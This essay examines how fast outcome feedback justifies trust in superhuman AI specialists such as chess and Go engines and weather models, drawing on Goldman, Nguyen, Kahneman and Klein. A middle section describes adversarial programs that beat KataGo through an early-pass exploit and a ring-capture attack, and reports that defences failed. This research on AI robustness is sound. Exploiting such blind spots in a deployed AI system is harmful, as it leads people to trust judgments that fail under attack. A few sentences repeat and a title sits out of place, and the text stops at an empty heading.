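# Fast outcome feedback as the basis of trust in superhuman AI specialists, and what could replace it

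## How results can justify trust without understanding

People routinely act on the output of computer systems whose workings they cannot follow. Chess players accept an engine's assessment of a position even when no grandmaster can explain it. Airlines use numerical weather forecasts to plan routes, and biologists design experiments around protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Chess engines and AlphaFold are superhuman specialists, meaning AI systems that outperform the best people at one bounded task. Their users practise deference, which is acting on a judgment because of its source without being able to check it.

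A patient who takes a prescribed drug defers to a doctor, but the doctor can give reasons and a second doctor can follow them. Nobody can follow a chess engine through the millions of positions behind a move. One explanation of why it has still been reasonable to defer to such systems is that people could check their results quickly and publicly. An engine wins or loses within hours, and a forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked tomorrow. This is outcome feedback, which is information from the world about whether a judgment was right that reaches people independently of whoever made the judgment. On this explanation, people could trust the engine without understanding it because they could count its wins.

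General AI systems work across many kinds of task, including open-ended research and advice. Someone who asks such a system which line of research to fund, or whether a treaty will hold for thirty years, may receive an unscored judgment, meaning one whose result will come too late, be too ambiguous or never come. If quick results were the reason to trust chess engines, then the engines' success gives little reason to trust a general AI's unscored judgments, and trust in those judgments needs another basis.

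### Goldman's novice

In the standard philosophical version of this question about human experts, from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a novice must choose between two specialists who contradict each other. The novice lacks the training to settle the issue, so he has to judge the specialists instead. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence he might use: which of the two argues better, how many other specialists agree with each, what credentials and appraisals they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Several of these are unreliable. For example, agreement among many specialists adds little if they all take their view from the same few leaders. Goldman writes that the specialists' track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence".

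Goldman points out that scoring a specialist's past answers requires knowing the right answers, which a novice does not know. His solution is that outsiders can sometimes check later what they cannot check now. He calls a statement esoteric when only specialists can evaluate it from a given position, and exoteric when anybody there can. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but ordinary people in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner cannot tell which repair would fix it, but can tell afterwards whether it runs.

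Now suppose that one person keeps making esoteric statements that prove right once they become exoteric. The novice can infer that this person has information, and a method for using it, that the novice lacks, without learning what the method is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers. For example, a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first planned a moon landing chose one sequence of steps out of indefinitely many. A track record is the accumulated scored results of a person or system on a defined kind of task, and Goldman's argument is the basic case for trusting a track record without understanding what produced it.

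He acknowledges its limits. A juror who hears two rival expert witnesses, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to check their track records. But trust can extend from a few proven experts to the people they train or whose competence they vouch for, so not everyone needs a track record of their own.

Goldman's discussion of bias also bears on who should report results. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may come from which drugs the companies chose to study, but a reader outside the field cannot tell how much. That is a reason to want results reported by someone with no stake in them.

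### Fields with a test and fields without one

Goldman's argument works only where outsiders can judge the results. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by Nguyen, sorts fields on this basis. A field is "obvious" if it produces some result whose success an average adult can recognise. For example, an average adult can test a self-declared axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing at a target. Sometimes the test applies only to a field as a whole. Most passengers cannot assess a single claim by an aeronautical engineer, but they have reason to trust the profession because planes rarely fall out of the sky. That in turn gives them reason to trust the profession's licences and peer review. Other fields are "subtle", because it takes expertise to tell good work from bad. Nguyen's candidates include number theory, particle physics and abstract expressionist painting. The distinction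 is a matter of degree, since checking an accountant takes some algebra, which many but not all people know.

People can sometimes judge a field they can't evaluate directly by the results of another field that depends on it. Nguyen takes this idea, called indirect calibration, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Few people can evaluate particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs or a bomb explodes. Those results give people reason to trust the engineers, and in turn the physicists.

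A cognitive island is a field that has no test outsiders can read and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely cases. On an island, only experts can identify other experts, so people with poor judgment tend to choose poor advisers, who then make their judgment worse. This can happen without laziness or malice. Nguyen also allows for "cognitive swamps", where tests and links exist but are so obscure that the field behaves like an island for a time. One example, which Nguyen borrows from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high finance before the mortgage crash.

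This map applies to tasks as well as fields, and a general AI will move across it within a single conversation. It may fix a program, which runs or crashes, and then give an opinion on a moral question. Indirect calibration might help us judge outputs like the moral opinion, but only where something we can check depends on them. The program and the opinion are connected only by coming from the same system, which is a much weaker link than the one between reactors and physics. A reactor would fail if the physics were badly wrong, but the program would run just as well if the moral opinion were foolish.

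### Learning a skill and checking it

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when a professional's intuition deserves trust, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have high validity, which means stable relationships between the cues a person can pick up and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders can meet both conditions because burning buildings give signs before they collapse and commanders see many fires. Practice doesn't help stock traders much, because prices already reflect whatever public information might have predicted them.

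People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his predictions were so often right because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

These conditions concern how experts learn, whereas Goldman and Nguyen ask how outsiders can check them. Mathematicians get quick correction from colleagues and become highly skilled, but a layman cannot tell their proofs from nonsense. This gap between skill and outsiders' ability to check it can be wider with machines. Kahneman and Klein point out that statistical formulas beat people in noisy environments where human intuition never becomes reliable, because a formula can detect weak cues and apply them with perfect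 consistency. An AI system may therefore have a skill that no person could have learned from the available feedback, but an outsider cannot find out without seeing results.

### Four jobs of feedback

Outcome feedback does four jobs in the life of a superhuman specialist, and arguments about trust often run them together.

It trains the system. Wins and losses adjust an engine's evaluation of positions much as thousands of hours of play adjust a chess master's.

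People can also use outcome feedback to choose among systems without a theory of how they reach their judgments. They only need to score the rivals on the same cases. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, most in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared the judgments of professionals with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in 8.

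A third use of results is to teach people when to rely on a system and when to ignore it. Kahneman and Klein describe expertise as "fractionated". For example, an auditor may be sound on accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. They think it is difficult for anyone, including the professional, to see where the skill stops. Confidence is a bad guide, so users have to find the boundary by watching results on both sides of it.

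Finally, feedback exposes failures after deployment. Kahneman and Klein say that when an algorithm replaces human judgment, people need to continuously monitor both its performance and changes in the world around it. They add that people become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge, so monitoring tends to lapse when it is the only safeguard left.

A substitute for outcome feedback may do one of these jobs but not the others. A developer can train a system on the approval of human raters, which arrives in seconds, and still have no evidence about whether the system's advice was good in the long run. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has drawn a related contrast between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A developer can also use a benchmark to pick the best of ten systems without learning whether that system is good enough to rely on. A system that passed every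 test before release can still fail when circumstances change, and only later results would reveal the failure.

### How many results are enough

Suppose a system has made n judgments, each plainly right or wrong, and all of them came out right. If its true failure rate were p, a clean run of n independent trials would occur with probability (1 − p)^n. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, one needs a run so long that a system with failure rate p would produce it at most one time in twenty:

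(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A failure rate of 10% requires 29 trials, and a rate of 1% requires 299. (Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good approximation.) How long that takes depends on how often the system makes a judgment and on the feedback delay, the time between a judgment and the result used to score it. With one judgment a year and a ten-year delay, the 29th judgment comes 28 years after the first and its result comes ten years after that, so the record takes 38 years to complete.

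| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | One judgment a day, result the next day | One judgment a year, result after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 days | 38 years |
| 1% | 299 | 299 days | 308 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 8 years | 3,004 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out a 10% failure rate to 46, which would take 55 years at the slow pace.

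These calculations rest on two assumptions that are harder to meet in slow domains. One is that the results are independent. An adviser could issue all 29 judgments in the first year and have its full record within eleven years, but the same wars and recessions would affect all of those judgments, and they might also share a hidden premise. If thirty results fall into six groups of five, and each group succeeds or fails together, they provide only as much evidence as six independent results. Six trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

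The other assumption is that the system, the kind of task and the way the world behaves all stay the same. One of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for using an algorithm is a low risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Over 38 years the developer will have replaced the system many times. One might trust a new version as Goldman trusts the pupils of proven experts, but he assumes that the teacher passed on the method that worked. For a retrained AI system, somebody would have to show that the method had carried over.

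Forecasts given as probabilities can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. About 80% of the events a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen, so one dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't mean the forecaster failed. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts, because with only 25 forecasts at 80%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see 18 or 22 of the events happen instead of 20.

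Calibration also doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another gives 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 20% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone planning a picnic. The Brier score, which is the mean of (forecast − outcome)², distinguishes them. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.16.

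Even a public track record scored without error can mislead people who rely on it too early. Huang's *Track Records* demonstrates this with a simulated community of researchers who try to estimate the bias of a coin. In each round, every researcher tosses the coin once, updates their estimate with some random error, and mixes the result with the opinions of the colleagues who have the best prediction records so far. The community did worse than a comparison group whose members used only their own data, and its most respected members were no longer reliably its most accurate. Some researchers had good early records through luck, and others adopted their opinions. Soon everyone believed much the same thing, so their opinions varied too little for later results to show who was actually good.

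When the simulated researchers waited for 50 tosses before listening to each other, accuracy improved greatly. Huang doubts that real communities can often wait that long. This is a toy model of experts who influence one another, not of outsiders choosing among them, and Huang also discusses a similar model with slower learning that gave far more optimistic results. Still, it is easy to imagine the same mechanism among AI advisers. One adviser makes a few striking early predictions and gains a large following, and the rival opinions that might have exposed it disappear.

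### Whether novices can read a record

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman asks novices to weigh credentials, consensus or past success in a live dispute, which takes expertise they lack. Levy accepts that people use such criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply the same criteria and end up trusting the wrong new sources too.

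Levy's first example of a track record is a car mechanic's. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the car needed them. Finding that out would require comparing many drivers and mechanics, ideally with drivers assigned at random. Larger questions are even harder to settle. Economists and epidemiologists disagree about whether pandemic lockdowns did more good than harm, and part of the disagreement is over what to count. Levy notes that researchers have attributed more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, while other work finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions, and deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. If specialists cannot agree on how good or bad the outcomes were, a novice has little hope of using them to judge a track record.

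Nguyen had asked the same question, whether it takes expertise to evaluate a track record, and answered "not necessarily". Ordinary people can evaluate an expert's record when the work has an effect outside the field that they can understand. For example, they can see that a car that would not start this morning now starts.

I think the two are closer than they look.

The two positions are closer than they look. Levy concedes that the test works in simple cases, and adds that where a track record is easy to read, people have already used it to settle their disputes. For example, nobody still argues about whether chess engines outplay grandmasters. His objection therefore barely weakens the claim that results justified trust in superhuman specialists. It is, however, a strong reason to doubt that the method can be extended to contested policy advice, where Nguyen would expect a swamp or an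 island anyway.

The brake pads example is more troublesome because it falls on the side of Nguyen's line that he calls obvious. A good result after following advice does not show that the advice was needed, or that the alternative would have been worse. Chess largely avoids this problem because an engine can play thousands of games against opponents who choose differently. A government that follows an AI system's recommendation cannot observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

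### Whether trust needs someone to answer for the result

Another objection is that reliability is not enough, even if results can show it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from a view she finds widespread among philosophers of science. On this view, modern research is collective and depends on trust, because no member of a large team can verify everything the others did. People can rely on a rope or a thermometer and be disappointed, but trust in this sense requires an agent who can betray it and whom others can hold responsible for fraud or carelessness.

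A biologist who does not understand her microscope can rely on it by trusting the engineers who understand it and answer for its design. Koskinen argues that this kind of trust fails with AI. In Paul Humphreys's philosophical account, a process is essentially opaque to people if, given human limits, they could never know all the elements that matter to its result. Many AI systems are opaque in this way even to their developers, so there is no one who understands the system and can take full responsibility for it. Koskinen's example is a printed patch of psychedelic colour that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in view, the classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture, and it is not entirely clear why the attack works.

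The opposing view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed for computer simulations. It adapts an older theory of Goldman's, on which a belief has justification if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. An espresso machine that reliably makes good coffee raises the probability that the next cup will be good, and the drinker need not know how it works. Likewise, researchers have justification for believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody could survey its every step. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

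- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world
- robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models agree
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Each source must have grounds of its own, in what they call a "retrospective reliability chain", and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*

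A 2026 paper applies the theory to teams of people and AI systems. It treats reliability as a defeasible reason to act on an output, meaning that further evidence can overturn it.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), which extends this theory to machine learning, defines reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs, not merely a track record. As a warning, Durán cites a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort over 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They measured its accuracy at about 95%. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the first result. Durán holds that they still had no justification for judging from a face that someone is a criminal. A track record supports trust only in what its results tested, and these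 results tested agreement with the labels on one collection of photographs. Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more diverse collection.

Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and leave out responsibility. They could partly answer her by saying that someone can be responsible for testing a system without understanding its insides. That person would answer for the choice of cases, the honesty of the scoring and the decision to withdraw the system when it fails. This is less than Koskinen asks for, since nobody would be responsible for choices hidden in the computation. But it may be enough in practice for a superhuman specialist with thousands of independent results, because other people can repeat the tests and catch a careless or dishonest tester.

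The reply weakens as results become scarce. Durán and Formanek observe that justification in climate science depends more on expert knowledge than on validation, because there is too little data to validate against. They also consider expert knowledge a rather weak source of reliability on its own, since it can be idiosyncratic. So where outcomes are lacking, their theory relies mostly on the judgment of experts, who need a track record or some other reason to be believed.

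## Chess and Go engines

Board games provide the clearest outcome feedback. The rules determine who won, so players and spectators can check the result. Games between people finish within hours, and games between engines often finish within minutes. Developers can run as many engine games as their computing power allows. If quick, independent results can ever justify deferring to an AI, they should do so in board games.

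### How engines learn from wins and losses

Early chess engines combined enormous amounts of calculation with human-written rules for judging positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody found rules of thumb that worked in Go, so Go programs had to learn from records of human games or from play against themselves.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely by self-play. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search explores likely continuations, using the network to decide which ones to follow. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates for the positions in that game are closer to the actual result, and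 so that it gives higher probabilities to the moves the search explored most. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The method labels every position in a game with the final result rather than judging each move separately. Some labels are therefore wrong, such as those for positions after a blunder that the winner's opponent failed to exploit. These errors mostly cancel out over millions of games, which is why the method needs so many.

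Game results also let people compare engines that work in very different ways. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, while examining about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Judging the two by search speed would have given the wrong answer about which was stronger.

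### Elo ratings

Chess organisations and engine testers summarise results as Elo ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a 400-point advantage gives about 91%. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain points, and players who score less lose them.

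Suppose a developer changes an engine and hopes the new version is 20 Elo points stronger. Its expected score against the old version is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 52.9%. If no games are drawn, the average score over n games between equal engines has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To distinguish 52.9% from equality at 95% confidence, the developer needs 1.96 × 0.5/√n to be no larger than 0.0288, which takes roughly 1,160 games. Even then, an engine that really is 20 points stronger has only about an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,370 games. Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make the average score less variable. If half the games are drawn, the requirement of 1,160 games falls to about 580.

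The comparison requires more than a thousand fast games, which a few computers can play in a day. With one result a year, it would take more than a thousand years.

Ratings become less informative when one side always wins, because the formula then has no finite answer. An updated version of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, won 60 online games in a row against professionals around the start of 2017. That streak rules out a loss rate above about 5% in such games, but it doesn't show how large the gap in strength is. Handicap games can measure the gap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, an open-source engine, 2–1 with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary. Ten years of defeats in even games had evidently left experts unsure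 how far behind people were. Three games are too few to settle the question, since two players who were exactly equal at that handicap would each win such a series half the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

### Positions with a known answer

An endgame tablebase gives the exact result, under perfect play, of every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. To build one, a program first finds every position in which a player is checkmated, and then works backwards. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every available move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these rules repeatedly until it can label no more positions, and the remaining ones are draws.

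A tablebase can therefore score a single move. A move that turns a win into a draw is an error, even if the opponent blunders afterwards and loses. The tablebase includes no explanation of its results, but people can trust them because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the calculation.

But a game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and *Learning to Play* puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47. For nearly all of them, people have only an engine's estimate, and estimates change. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares new and old evaluations of openings on a small Go board. Most lines that the engine considered drawn stayed stable, but its evaluations of some variations changed a lot. In chess, Fluri and co-authors found that a superhuman engine could evaluate positions inconsistently, so even an engine far stronger than any person can be wrong about a particular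 position.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals generally thought that playing so far from the edge at that stage gave away too much territory along the side.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes Move 37 as a complete surprise to both Lee and the commentators. One commentator on the English-language broadcast said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had already lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play such a move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match 4–1. The move became the standard example of a machine finding something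 that people had missed.

AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that its 37th move was good, because a strong player can win despite an inferior move. The match score is also weaker evidence of AlphaGo's strength than people tend to assume, since a given side would win 4–1 or 5–0 about 19% of the time if the two players were equal. AlphaGo's later run of 60 wins is much better evidence that it was stronger than professionals, but it doesn't show whether that move was good.

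In Shin's first game against KataGo, the engine's second move was so unusual that it made a month of preparation useless, and Shin went on to lose. Afterwards he said that the move by itself "may have been about a one-point mistake", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. If he is right, a slightly bad move was still very effective against him.

A proper test of move 37 would have strong engines play on from the position before it, thousands of times with that move and thousands of times with the best alternatives, and then compare the scores. Levy's example of the brake pads lacked this comparison, which is easy to make in games. The result would still depend on the engines, so if they all misjudged the same kind of position, the scores would reflect that mistake.

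### The attacks on KataGo

Go engines do share a mistake of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

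The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another adversary against the repaired engine, which exploited a deeper flaw. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

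This cyclic attack works even when KataGo searches heavily. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before a move. With 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to beat the best people, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end home computers, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

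People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and experienced Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading engines.

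The adversary itself plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. This conflicts with the assumption behind Elo ratings that strength fits on a single scale. A 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an advantage of more than 600 points, so those games alone would rank the adversary far above KataGo, which ranks far above every human. A rating predicts results against opponents similar to those already faced, and the adversary was unlike KataGo's earlier opponents.

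### Why ordinary games had missed the flaw

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

During self-play, KataGo plays against copies of itself, which have the same strengths and blind spots. The dangerous positions arise only if one side plays many moves of a plan that looks hopeless, which a copy of KataGo is unlikely to do. The network therefore gets few examples of the plan working. Strong human players also avoid the plan, because it loses against a competent opponent.

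The millions of games in KataGo's record came from opponents who were trying to play well, so they were not a random sample of all the games it might play. A long clean record can put a tight limit on the failure rate in games of that kind. But it is very weak evidence about games in which the opponent looks for ways to make KataGo fail, and another million ordinary games would not have helped much.

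Fast results still exposed the flaw once someone looked for it. The adversary could try a plan, lose, adjust and try again faster than any slow domain allows. The same speed has since made it easy to test whether repairs work.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired versions, the adversary used a slightly different form of the same attack to win 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits.

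*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One ran for nine rounds, and in each round an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The other was a new engine trained on a vision transformer, which processes the whole board together, instead of the convolutional network that most Go engines use. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so, as *Beyond the Board* explains, it might handle rings poorly when they are larger than the area it takes in at once.

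None of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary:

| Defended engine | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network, attacked by a different method | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
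| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same engine and adversary, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks were variations on the ring. The exception, in the second row, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing.

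The defences made attacks take more computing, and the 4% shows that extra search sometimes helps a great deal. Protecting an engine against any one fixed attack also took little computing. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, but finding the attacks in their arms race took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Since the transformer failed too, they regard self-play as a likely cause. KataGo recently added support for transformers, but these results give little reason to expect that change alone to remove the flaw.

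What bothers me most here is how easy the lesson is for people.

Human players see only minor differences between the attacks and can explain the defence to a novice. KataGo saw many examples and still did not learn the general idea. There was no sign of this in its record, because wins don't show which ideas produced them.

### Whether understanding added anything

Game results established that chess and Go engines were stronger than people, and understanding how the engines played contributed little to that conclusion. Such understanding might still add something afterwards. Schut and colleagues tested directly whether people can learn chess concepts from AlphaZero.

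The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's chess network. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for directions linked to the plans AlphaZero chose. They kept a concept only if examples of it improved the play of another AI system that lacked it, and if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

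Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The study reports the scores without names:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
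| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also describe no control group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gain could come from practice or from an easier second set.

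Another limitation is that the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, since a grandmaster scored a point for choosing its move. It did not test whether the players won more games afterwards. Treating AlphaZero's moves as correct is reasonable only because its results had already shown how strong it was.

Still, the grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned more than the moves themselves. One explained that a bishop move was better than the natural alternative because it provokes a pawn advance, and the advanced pawn later becomes a target. Understanding that reason, unlike merely copying the engine, lets a player look for the same idea in other positions.

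The result of Shin's match offers some evidence that understanding helps people play better, even if they did not need it to know which engine to trust. In the second game, KataGo opened with one of the long, intricate sequences that engines have brought into Go. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and won by 4.5 points. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human. This is one expert's opinion, and it cannot be tested directly.

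Understanding an engine's internal workings might also help people find flaws before an opponent does. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one position but not the other. In one layer of the network, a few channels responded very differently to the two positions, and training against the attack changed the same channels. These channels are a promising clue about where the error arises, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already won with them.

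## Weather forecasts and climate projections

Weather forecasters learn whether they were right almost as quickly as chess players do. A forecaster who issues a five-day forecast on Monday can score it on Saturday, and will have issued several more by then. Climate projections describe the same atmosphere and use much of the same physics, but nobody can finish scoring a projection of warming to 2060 before 2060, so people who rely on such projections need some other reason to believe them.

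### How meteorologists score a forecast

Conventional forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs what many meteorologists consider the best physics-based model.

Meteorologists can compare a forecast with direct observations from weather stations, buoys and satellites. But stations are sparse over oceans and deserts, and a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast describes an area many kilometres wide. Meteorologists can instead compare the forecast with an analysis, which is the best reconstruction of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A forecasting centre makes an analysis by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations. ECMWF made ERA5,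 a widely used dataset, by applying a single version of this method to decades of past weather. Because an analysis is partly the output of a physics-based model, it is a less independent test of a forecast than the rules of chess are of a chess program.

The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ ),

where fᵢ is the forecast for grid cell i, oᵢ is the value in the analysis, and wᵢ is a weight for the cell's area. Because the formula squares the errors, one error of six degrees counts as much as nine errors of two degrees. This rewards caution. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 30 or 40 has an expected squared error of 50. The best forecast by this measure is a temperature that will not occur.

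To represent uncertainty, forecasters run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ average |x − x′|,

where y is the actual value, and x and x′ are members of the ensemble. The first term is the average error of the members, and the second gives credit for spread. Suppose three members predict 28, 30 and 32 degrees, and the temperature reaches 33. The score is 3 − 0.89 = 2.11, and lower is better. Three members that all predict 30 score 3. If the temperature had been exactly 30, the spread-out ensemble would have scored 0.44 and the other a perfect 0. The CRPS is equivalent to adding up Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold, so over many forecasts it rewards both calibration and precision.

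### One five-day forecast

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai and caused insured losses of about $3 billion. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how three AI weather models, including Google DeepMind's neural network GraphCast, forecast the storm.

The forecast starts at noon, Universal Time, on 11 April, with light rain over Iran and an area of low pressure extending over the northern Arabian Peninsula. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at that time and six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its prediction as the new current state and repeats the process. After 20 steps, the forecast reaches noon on 16 April and shows more than 50 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across centred on Dubai.

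The ERA5 value was 60 mm, so the forecast was less than 10 mm too low. The timing was right to within one or two six-hour steps, and the predicted total for the whole storm was about 10% too low. The researchers ran this forecast after the event, but the training data ended years before the storm and contained no 12-hour total above 33 mm for that area.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the 60 mm itself. ERA5 is coarse and does not directly use the observations most relevant to rainfall, so a dense network of rain gauges might have given a different score. A model could also have missed the flood and kept an excellent global RMSE, because the RMSE averages this one squared error with hundreds of thousands of others.

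### How AI models earned operational use

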